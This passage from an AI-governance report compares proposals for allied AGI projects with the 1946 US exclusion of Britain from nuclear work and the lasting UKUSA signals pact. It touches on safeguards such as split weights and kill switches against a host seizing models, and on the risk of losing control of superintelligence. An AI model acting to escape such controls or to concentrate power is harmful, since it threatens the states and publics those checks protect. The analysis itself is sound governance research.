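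Forethought based the plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes, but important decisions also needed some allied support. Members had free access to all the inventions and technical data, but the AGI treaty does not offer this. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent.

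The AGI treaty would be an interim arrangement too. Its members would agree final terms within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that came sooner. This timing could be very bad for the allies. The United States wanted Intelsat partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed ground stations abroad, so it still had reasons to compromise when the members renegotiated. If AGI had given the United States a decisive lead, it might have no comparable reason to compromise.

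The plan's main protections against an American takeover are the split weights and the kill switches, and the draft treaty mentions neither. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, suggests in a footnote that the weights could be split using Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. Shamir's method usually hides an encryption key as a point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on the same curve. With a suitable curve, any six founders could combine their points to work out the key, while five would learn nothing about it.

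This would protect the weights better in storage than in use. A data centre usually has to decrypt a model to train or run it, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy it. Special hardware could make copying harder. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if doing so is technically feasible.

A kill switch could stop a data centre that the United States had seized, but it would also cut off the ally that used it. It would be little help if the Americans had already moved the weights elsewhere, or if they gave their allies a weaker version of the model. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. Alternatively, each founder could own a fraction of the chips and have the means to destroy them. The plan's author has become more hesitant about an international project in general, partly because he now thinks it more likely that commercial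 incentives will make AI safe without one.

### A partnership without the United States

An Oxford research group published the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025. It leaves out the United States, and so avoids an American host. Its 29 authors write for what they call "bridge powers", meaning countries with strong AI researchers and industries that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They do not name the founding members, though most of their examples are European.

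Each member would contribute what it could in money, computing, data or staff, and might receive access in proportion, as in some other scientific collaborations. The work would take place at a few core facilities. Europe's Jupiter supercomputer in Germany already had 24,000 AI chips, and the European Union planned five much larger data centres with at least 100,000 each by 2027. Together, those five would have roughly half as many chips as the United States had in October 2025, but American companies were expanding too. The blueprint argues that a partnership could partly make up for having fewer chips with better methods. Another aim is to bring researchers home, and the blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as potential recruits. That number includes anyone who came from outside the United States and China, even if they now work in California and don't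 want to leave.

The blueprint lists "guaranteed, cheap access" to the joint models among the benefits of membership. But it leaves the founders to decide whether members would receive licences, use a central service or get something else, so the guarantee is an aim that still needs a contract. The blueprint argues that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model. This is plausible when the group is deciding whether to exclude non-members, but less so if the country hosting the main data centre decides to keep the model for itself.

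The larger risk comes from outside the partnership. The blueprint's endnotes acknowledge that computing power in practice means American chips, which the plan assumes members could keep buying. The US government made buying them easier for most of Europe in November 2026 and could make it harder again. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, argues that no country outside the United States and China can secure every layer of the AI supply chain, however much it spends, and that other countries can choose only which kind of dependence to manage.

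In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers would waste money and time by building frontier models at all costs. He recommends several deals to import the best models, backed by less advanced domestic ones. Yet *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an introduction to an interview, says he urges these countries to band together and build their own. He may have changed his mind, or he may object only to each country trying alone. The case for a joint effort is stronger, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can together preserve an independence that none could preserve alone.

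### MAGIC, the proposal of 2023

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. An international treaty would create it, perhaps with the United States and China among its sponsors, and every country could join. Members would support the laboratory and ban training on their territory above a compute limit, for which the paper suggested 10²⁴ operations. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4, which was already on the market, had used about twenty times that amount in training.

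The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its staff would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. MAGIC would share benefits such as medical discoveries, and later perhaps the profits from more general AI, fairly among its members. But it would vet its research before passing it on, even to researchers from member countries, and a country might join without getting any access to the internal work.

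The proposal does not give voting rules or explain what would happen if MAGIC stopped sharing. A neutral host that seized the laboratory would find it harder to exploit than the United States would, but the laboratory itself might become too powerful for its members to control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns more generally that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

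### Ratification, weights, withdrawal and spies

| | Belfield | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a legislature ratify it? | **Silent.** Governments agree the structure and funding | **Silent.** The draft treaty has no ratification clause | **Silent** | Implied by the treaty, but the authors leave legislation aside |
| Who physically holds the weights? | The project, in the United States; perhaps also licence holders in member countries | Encrypted parts with each founder in the plan; **silent** in the draft treaty | **Silent.** The founders decide how to provide access | Implied: the laboratory, in a neutral country |
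| Can a member withdraw its input at once? | It can leave at any time; **silent** on money and chips already supplied | Kill switches could stop the data centres in the plan; the draft treaty is **silent** | **Silent** | **Silent** |
| Does a spy case suspend access? | **Silent**, despite strict American security rules | **Silent** | **Silent** | **Silent** on states; individuals face prison |

The omission of legislatures matters most for the plans that include the United States. A president could join either plan through an executive agreement, and Congress could later pass a law that made the agreement impossible to carry out. Even Forethought's "treaty" might be only an executive agreement under American law. If Congress approved the project and appropriated money for it, allies would at least know that legislators had seen the terms.

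None of the proposals gives a member a clear right to take back its contributions. A member that hosted a data centre could order it to stop work, but no member would have an obvious way to recover chips in another country or the knowledge its researchers had shared. A right to leave "at any time" is therefore most useful to a member that contributes in instalments, because it can withhold the rest.

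Belfield discusses Klaus Fuchs in a footnote and notes that the other atomic spies included several Americans. To guard against spying, he proposes vetting and guarded buildings, which might prevent a leak but do not determine what happens after one. Since American agencies would vet the staff, they could exclude a member country's researchers by withdrawing their clearances, without the United States breaking any promise. A better agreement might let the host suspend the people under suspicion for a fixed period while their country kept its access to the models.

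### Why a host might want to keep its allies

Allies could share the cost. Belfield thinks frontier clusters could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and that lenders might prefer to lend smaller amounts to several governments. But in Forethought's plan the eight allied founders would together pay only 15 per cent, and American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 without allied help. The allies' money would also give the host little reason to keep sharing once the model was ready, because the host would already have spent it.

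The host would also need allied machines, factories and researchers. This is a better reason because it would need them again for each new generation of chips. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that a strong position in the supply chain would help a country in almost every future they consider. However, Forethought proposes to attract the United States with guaranteed supplies of chips, perhaps even a promise that the most advanced ones would go only to the joint project. Allies that gave such guarantees would give up their best means of enforcing the rest of the agreement.

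Belfield and Forethought both expect allied oversight to make the project safer and to limit the power of any one leader. Belfield adds that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because the project's members would have to be persuaded to take part. These benefits depend on the allies being able to block decisions. If Washington only has to consult them, China has little reason to feel reassured. But a president who wanted more power would see a real allied veto as a reason to proceed without the allies.

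Secrets shared with allies can also leak from more places. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. But an intelligence report usually covers one subject, whereas a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model.

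Allies could also threaten to build a rival project, sell equipment to China or close their markets. Forethought argues that these threats would be more believable if governments thought AGI was close, and would not need to be very believable if the allies asked for little. Threats would be hardest to use if AI progress were fast and the best models were far ahead of the alternatives. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the United States would then have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict access. A rival project would start too far behind to catch up quickly, although a country that supplied essential equipment could still slow the American one.

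In MAGIC, the host would need its members for a different reason, because they would enforce the ban on outside training. A country that lost its benefits could stop enforcing the ban and start training its own models. That threat would remain after the laboratory succeeded, unless its AI was by then powerful enough to enforce the ban without the members' help.

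## How far the nuclear precedent applies to an allied AI lead

None of the published designs for an allied AI project would reliably stop the host from keeping the best model for itself, so the other members would depend mainly on the host having its own reasons to share. The United States stopped sharing nuclear weapons work with Britain after 1945, which is the obvious ground for doubting that the host's reasons would last.

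An allied AI project would resemble the wartime nuclear one in several ways. Allies who pooled their AI work would commit money, equipment and experts before anyone knew whether the project would succeed, and would probably put most of the computers in the United States. The finished model would have military uses, so officials would want to keep much of the work secret. The partners would be friendly governments, but no court could force any of them to keep sharing.

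Frontier AI models also differ a good deal from atomic bombs. The American government built, owned and stored its bombs, while companies sell frontier models in many countries and replace them every few months. The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

### The argument in premises

The pessimistic argument from the nuclear case has four premises:

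1. As the bomb project succeeded, the United States needed its partners less.
2. The American promise to keep sharing did not bind Congress.
3. The United States then excluded its partners.
4. A country that gained a decisive lead from an allied AI project would be in the same position.

The conclusion is that this country would probably exclude its partners too.

The claim that cooperation depended on need is largely true. By 1945 the Americans could do without British physicists, but they still needed British agreement to buy uranium from the Congo. They stopped sharing plant designs but kept buying ore jointly with Britain. Cooperation continued where the Americans still needed Britain, which is some evidence that need was the cause.

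American officials had stopped sharing before the McMahon Act became law, so Congress did not start the break. The promise did not bind Congress, however, and a stronger one might have shortened the break.

The exclusion did happen, but it ended after twelve years. One case can't show that falling need and a weak promise generally lead to exclusion, so at least one other is needed for comparison. Assessing the last premise requires examining how AI differs from the bomb.

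The Economist's article in The Straits Times, published after the American order of 12 June 2026, lists Britain's exclusion among several American attempts to restrict advanced technologies. It notes that cooperation resumed in the 1950s, once Britain had technology of its own, and concludes that such control depends on the nature of the technology and on whether others can develop it independently.

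That is a fair lesson, but the summary describes the United States as having stopped "helping" a British programme. This leaves out the fact that matters most to members of a pool, which is that Britain had been a partner in the American programme and had contributed to it. A British bomb was also not enough to restore the exchange, since the agreement of 1958 came nearly six years after the first British test.

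The article's other main precedent is cryptography, the making of codes. The United States blocked exports of modern methods when they emerged in the 1970s, but they eventually became public anyway. The article compares frontier AI to both cases, since it may be too dangerous to release and also too easy to copy. The comparison with cryptography is less encouraging for allies than it looks, because anyone with an ordinary computer can use a published cipher, whereas a frontier model needs a data centre to run.

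### The signals agreement of 1946

Britain and the United States made another secret partnership, in signals intelligence, while the atomic one was collapsing, and it has lasted. Signals intelligence means intercepting other countries' communications and breaking their codes. The two countries had worked together on it since 1940 under wartime arrangements.

On 15 October 1945 Sir Edward Travis, the head of Britain's codebreaking agency, met American intelligence chiefs in Washington. The minutes of the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945) record that he proposed a complete "partnership" in which each side had access to the other's work. He argued that the branches of codebreaking were hard to separate, so any limit on sharing would weaken the whole effort. General Clayton Bissell asked what might end such an agreement. Travis replied that it could not be permanently binding,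 and the two men agreed it should continue only as long as it benefited both sides.

The Americans had some of the same worries as in the atomic talks. Commodore Thomas Inglis feared that economic intelligence might reach British businesses, much as Bush and Conant had suspected Imperial Chemical Industries. Travis told him that the Americans were protected because they could leave at any time. The Americans also worried about Congress, which was investigating the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Navy had to show the inquiry's lawyer decoded messages while trying to keep their source secret.

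Two weeks later the two sides approved a draft, the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945). It was an agreement between two boards of officials, one in each capital, and required no vote in either legislature. Its main terms were these:

- Each side would share what it intercepted and decoded without restriction, apart from exceptions that both accepted.
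- Either side could withhold a method or technique if its special interests required, but it had to notify the other and describe what it was withholding.
- Neither side could deal with outsiders on the subject unless the other agreed.
- Either side could end the whole agreement by giving notice.

The signed agreement also required each side to hand over its intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. After the war, British officials had to ask for atomic information, and the Americans could put off answering each request until the answer no longer mattered.

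The dates of the two negotiations are strikingly close.

| Date | Atomic energy | Signals intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | Truman, Attlee and King sign a vague memorandum on cooperation | The two boards approve a detailed draft |
| 15 February 1946 | The Americans say that a new agreement could not legally stay secret; King announces the spy case | The American board meets to approve the agreement |
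| 4–5 March 1946 | British police arrest Alan Nunn May | The two countries sign the agreement the next day |
| August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act | The exchange continues |
| 1948 | The *modus vivendi* allows exchange in nine areas | The partners complete their detailed arrangements, and Canada joins |

The minutes of STANCIB (1946), the board that by then oversaw American codebreaking, list approval of the signals agreement as the first item on 15 February. A State Department official attended. On the same day, the American members of the Combined Policy Committee objected to a secret atomic agreement under Article 102 of the UN Charter. In April, as the U.S. State Department recorded, they extended the objection to a committee minute. The signals agreement also came after the Charter took effect, yet the partners kept it secret for decades. A lawyer could have argued that the signals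 agreement was between two boards rather than two states, but could have tried a similar argument for the atomic committee.

The agreement, originally called BRUSA, became known as UKUSA. *UKUSA Agreement Release*, from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes the signing as reaffirming wartime cooperation. Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956, completing the group now known as the Five Eyes (NSA, 2010).

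### Why the signals partnership lasted

The Americans went on needing British help with intelligence. Aldrich (1998), in *British intelligence and the Anglo-American ‘Special Relationship’ during the Cold War*, finds that the intelligence partnership was much more stable than the nuclear one. The Soviet Union and Communist China were extremely hard to spy on, and Washington considered the British and Commonwealth contribution indispensable. Britain had listening stations in places such as Hong Kong, Cyprus and Ceylon, within reach of signals that nobody could collect from American soil. American officers disliked depending on the British and had hoped in 1945 to build their own network in Europe, but they could not easily buy access to the range of locations that the British Empire provided.

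Britain could also keep supplying intelligence, because its listening stations collected new intercepts every day, whereas a physicist could explain a calculation to the Americans only once. In 1968, after Britain had devalued its currency and announced its military withdrawal from east of Suez, the State Department reported that Britain had "never cut a less impressive figure in Washington's eyes". The same report still called intelligence and nuclear weapons the best proof that each country was the other's favoured partner, and described some British overseas sites as indispensable.

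Aldrich's second explanation is that sharing intelligence carried less strategic risk. A leaked intercept might reveal a source, but it would not give another country a weapon. The same allies were less willing to share intelligence when it concerned nuclear weapons. Each government withheld some of what it knew about the Soviet nuclear programme for fear of showing the other how to make a hydrogen bomb, even after both knew how.

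Intelligence work was also divided into narrow compartments, and a quarrel in one rarely spread to the others. In the winter of 1951–52, the two governments argued bitterly over secret operations to loosen Soviet control of eastern Europe. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought a British paper on the subject had "an appeasement ring to it". They still kept exchanging intelligence, as they did after Maclean fled to Moscow. Aldrich thinks Maclean's flight did far less damage to intelligence work than to atomic cooperation.

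E-International Relations' *The Redemption of British-American Special Intelligence Relationship* describes a less steady relationship, which had weakened by the 1960s as the British Empire shrank and the exposure of Soviet agents destroyed trust in British reliability. Engelsberg Ideas' *Five Eyes* reports that Henry Kissinger demanded that signals exchange with Britain be suspended in 1973 because of disputes over Europe and the Middle East. In the 1980s the United States reduced the intelligence it shared with New Zealand after that country refused to admit nuclear-armed ships. UKUSA survived these disputes, but a small member could still lose part of its access if it offended Washington.

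American satellites eventually replaced much of what the British sites had provided, but the partnership continued. By then the agencies jointly staffed stations, shared networks and divided the work worldwide, and officials who used the intelligence seldom knew which country had collected it. Engelsberg Ideas' account suggests that the partners could not separate without seriously harming their own work. CSIS's *The Case for Cooperation* is more critical of daily practice and finds that regulations and technology lag behind the leaders' commitments, but it still calls this the deepest intelligence alliance in the world.

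The comparison with UKUSA weakens the argument about Congress. UKUSA had no more protection from Congress than the Quebec Agreement did, and either side could leave at will, yet it outlasted the Hyde Park promise, which on paper neither government could end alone. Congress may have had less occasion to interfere with UKUSA because codebreaking stayed inside the armed services, whereas it had to pass a law deciding who would own the atomic plants. The comparison does support the argument about need, at least for the first few decades.

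The two cases differ in more than one way, so comparing them cannot show whether continuing need or lower risk mattered more. For AI, continuing need may encourage sharing while risk discourages it. A project that trained a new model every year would keep needing chips, electricity and staff, as the codebreakers kept needing intercepts. But a model that could give its holder a decisive lead would be at least as risky to share as a bomb design.

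A breach may also be harder to notice with AI. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Travis warned during the negotiations that each partner would notice if the other held anything back and would soon grow suspicious. Agencies that exchange material every day soon notice a gap, but allies who only send questions to a model in someone else's data centre may not know that the host has a better one.

### An illustration of when sharing pays

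The following calculation is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It shows how the host's choice could depend on two lengths of time: how long its lead matters, and how soon its partners can make exclusion costly. The host gains by sharing if

B − L ≥ E − R × max(0, 1 − D/H)

where the letters have these meanings:

- B is the value to the host of what its partners would go on contributing.
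- L is what it would lose through leaks if it shared.
- E is what it would gain from having the technology to itself.
- R is the cost to the host of the partners' retaliation, if the retaliation lasted as long as the lead. Retaliation could mean building a rival system, withholding supplies or taking business elsewhere.
- D is the delay, in years, before the retaliation takes effect.
- H is the number of years for which the lead matters.

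The left side is the host's net gain from sharing, and the right side is its net gain from exclusion. The fraction 1 − D/H is the part of the lead's useful life that remains when retaliation begins. If the partners take longer than the lead's useful life to respond, the fraction would be negative, so the formula sets it to zero because the host has nothing left to lose by then.

Suppose that B is 3, L is 1, E is 5 and R is 8. Sharing is then always worth 2.

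| Situation | D | H | Cost of retaliation | Value of exclusion | Better choice for the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response, long lead | 6 years | 12 years | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | Share |
| Slow response, short lead | 2 years | 1 year | 0 | 5 | Exclude |
| Fast response, short lead | 3 months | 1 year | 8 × 0.75 = 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | Share |

With these values, sharing is worthwhile whenever the delay is no more than five-eighths of the lead. Partners would have seven and a half years to respond to a twelve-year lead, but only seven and a half months to respond to a one-year lead. So a short lead does not protect the partners unless they can act quickly. A country that needs two years to build a replacement would have strong bargaining power if the lead were twelve years, but none if it were one year.

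The formula simplifies by treating the value of exclusivity as fixed, although a longer lead would probably be worth more. It also assumes that the host cannot prevent retaliation. If a decisive lead let the host stop its partners from building a rival system or cutting off supplies, R would fall to zero and exclusion would be the better choice however long the lead lasted.

### Why 1946 could still end in exclusion

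The first row of the table roughly follows Britain's timing. Britain had its own bomb six years after the McMahon Act, and full exchange resumed twelve years after it. On those numbers the United States should have kept sharing, but it stopped. Several explanations are possible, and most require only a modest change in the numbers.

British retaliation may have done the Americans much less harm than 8. A British bomb was no threat to the United States, and it added to the forces facing the Soviet Union. Britain also needed American loans and protection, so it could not withhold uranium for long. With a six-year delay and a twelve-year lead, the harm from retaliation has to be at least 6 for sharing to be worthwhile. If the harm is 2, exclusion is worth 4 to the host and sharing is worth 2.

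The partners' contribution may also have been smaller. B should include only what the host would lose by excluding its partners, and the Americans found that they could refuse Britain the plant designs and still buy ore jointly with it. If B was 1 rather than 3, the leaks would cancel out the whole benefit of sharing. Fear of spies could also have favored exclusion, which becomes the better choice once L rises above 2. After Nunn May's arrest, many Americans would have put L higher than that.

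American officials may also have had a shorter lead in mind. If they cared mainly about staying ahead of the Soviet Union, the relevant period ended when Moscow got a bomb. According to Aldrich, American analysts at one point considered 1953 the most likely date, while British analysts expected it in 1954. A lead running from the McMahon Act to 1953 would have lasted seven years and left only one year for a British bomb to matter, so exclusion would have been worth about 3.9. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years, so he presumably valued the monopoly more highly, and a higher E also favours exclusion.

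But nobody in Washington made this calculation. The formula assumes one decision-maker who knows the facts and can choose either course. In 1946 Congress did not know the terms of the bargain, and the officials who did were not arguing for sharing, even if it would have been in America's interest. An AI host could make the same kind of mistake, which gives allies a reason not to rely on its interests alone.

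### Companies, customers and remote access

In 1946 the American government owned the atomic plants. No company lost sales when it cut Britain off, so the Manhattan Project's contractors had no commercial reason to argue for Britain. Private companies own the frontier models of 2026 and want foreign customers, which gives them a reason to argue for those customers in Washington, as Anthropic did in June.

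However, Anthropic switched its models off when the order came and negotiated afterwards. A company's commercial interest may shorten a ban, but it did not prevent this one. Companies can also exclude allies without an order, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 before British testers had examined it. A joint project might further weaken the protection that allies get from companies' commercial interest. If the project owned the models, the companies would be its contractors and would have less to gain from foreign sales.

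Business from the allies is still worth a lot to the United States as a whole. Europe's payments to America for intellectual-property products rose fivefold in about a decade, according to the article in The Straits Times. The article also argues that American policy should not push other countries towards China, and notes that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign, so a lasting ban would have stopped much of the company's own research. In 1946, by contrast, the Americans could send the remaining British scientists home without losing much.

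Customers pay mainly for the ordinary product, so the United States could keep its best models for its own agencies and sell allies the second-best ones with little loss of revenue. The incentive to share the best model would weaken further if it could do valuable research, because exclusive use might then be worth more than its owner could earn by renting it out.

A host can also let others use an AI model over a network without giving them the model itself. The host can watch for misuse and limit what each user may ask. Bomb designs could not be shared this way, because a British engineer who had seen the plans of a plutonium plant would have kept the knowledge of how to build one. In the illustration, remote access lowers L, the harm from leaks, which makes sharing more attractive.

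Remote access also makes it easier to exclude allies. Britain kept what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos and used it to build a bomb, but a country that has only sent requests to a model would have little to build on after losing access. Remote access therefore makes allies more likely to receive something but less likely to keep it in a dispute.

The UKUSA draft dealt with a similar difference by treating intelligence and the methods of obtaining it separately. It gave each side more freedom to withhold methods, but a side that withheld them had to tell the other and describe what it was keeping back. An AI agreement could copy this by letting the host keep its weights and training methods to itself while requiring it to tell members when it had a better model than the one they were using. The host would not have to share that model, but its partners would learn of it earlier and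 could start responding sooner.

### Chip-making and the length of a lead

Allies have more control over the inputs to AI than Britain had over uranium. Each type of equipment on the international list of nuclear-related goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. The Americans reduced their need for Congolese uranium by finding ore elsewhere, but they would find it harder to replace a Dutch company's chip-making machines or a Taiwanese company's factories.

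Demand for chips may also keep growing. Belfield calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing as its GPT-2, and that a similar jump is possible by 2030. A data centre for that jump would need tens of millions of today's chips and five gigawatts of electricity, which he estimates is about what a city of a million people uses. A host that planned to build on this scale would have a strong reason to keep its suppliers content, much as the United States had reason to keep British listening stations.

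A ban on new machines works slowly, so its force depends on how long the lead matters. The host would have to take the threat seriously if the lead mattered for ten years, but if it mattered for one year, the allies would be in the situation in the second row of the table, where retaliation comes too late to affect the outcome.

AI leads have been short so far. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. An ally that lost access to an American model might therefore find a substitute within months, whereas Britain needed six years to build its own bomb.

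With the other numbers unchanged, a four-month delay makes sharing the better choice if the lead matters for a year. If the lead matters for only six months, exclusion is slightly better, at about 2.3 to 2. In cyber defence, the lead may matter for only a few months.

An ally might take longer than the four-month lag to replace everything it had lost. It would need enough compute to run the open model for its own hospitals, companies and armed forces, and Europe has far less compute than America. It would also depend on whoever released the model to release the next one. The four-month figure comes from a period when people everywhere were using the best models and publishing research about them. A host that kept its best model secret and used it to speed up its own research might pull further ahead.

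### Whether the lead would be decisive

The American atomic monopoly of 1945–49 was not decisive, and it ended four or five years earlier than American and British analysts had thought most likely. An AI lead could also end sooner than expected, because governments tend to know least about the rivals trying hardest to catch up.

This history is more reassuring about the effects of exclusion than about its likelihood. The United States excluded Britain even though the American lead was not decisive, because it believed secrecy was worth more than sharing. The host of an allied AI project could make the same decision merely because it hoped for a decisive lead, and its allies would suffer the delay and expense even if that hope proved false.

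The political scientist James Fearon makes a good case that the hope would be false. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To disarm an opponent, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons at once, with no chance to test the plan first. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect their controls from outside networks. Even a country with an enormous economic and military advantage could not safely invade such an opponent.

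Fearon's argument applies better to some allies than to others. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, although Britain relies on American missiles to deliver its warheads. Canada, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have none, and depend on the country that would be excluding them. Nuclear weapons would also do little against the pressures an ally is likely to face, such as losing access to the models its companies and armed forces use. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A president who thought AGI would be decisive might hoard it even if Fearon was right.

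*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is named after the wartime project and warns about races between enemies. Some Americans argue that the United States, perhaps with other democracies, must be the first to build superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) because whoever has it will dominate everyone else. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring such dominance, and try to show that this makes the race itself too dangerous.

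Their argument has three parts. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate others, a rival such as China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the system were powerful enough to defeat a great power, losing control of it would also endanger the country that built it, and a race would leave less time to make it safe. And if the builders did keep control, they would hold so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive.

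They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that nobody raced and races only because it fears that the other will. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. Inspections can solve a trust dilemma by showing each side that the other is holding back.

This conclusion does not carry over easily to the members of a pool, because the host may be better off excluding them even if it trusts them completely. Inspectors could tell the allies that the host was keeping a better model to itself, but Britain knew in 1946 that it was not receiving information, and knowing did not help. The allies would need something they could withhold from the host in response.

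Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would be possible only if AI improved military power very suddenly and undermined nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and stay roughly level. In that case the nuclear precedent fits fairly well, since excluded allies would lose time and money but could catch up, as Britain did. If the improvement were sudden, they might have no time to respond, and the renewal of US-British nuclear cooperation in 1958 would give them little reason to expect the same outcome.

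Their point about power at home also applies to any promise the host makes. Britain's trouble in 1946 was that a president's word did not bind Congress. Having Congress approve the next agreement would solve this only if Congress could still make the president keep it. If a few officials or executives controlled a system powerful enough to dominate other countries, they might be able to ignore Congress as well, leaving the allies with no American institution that could hold the host to its word.
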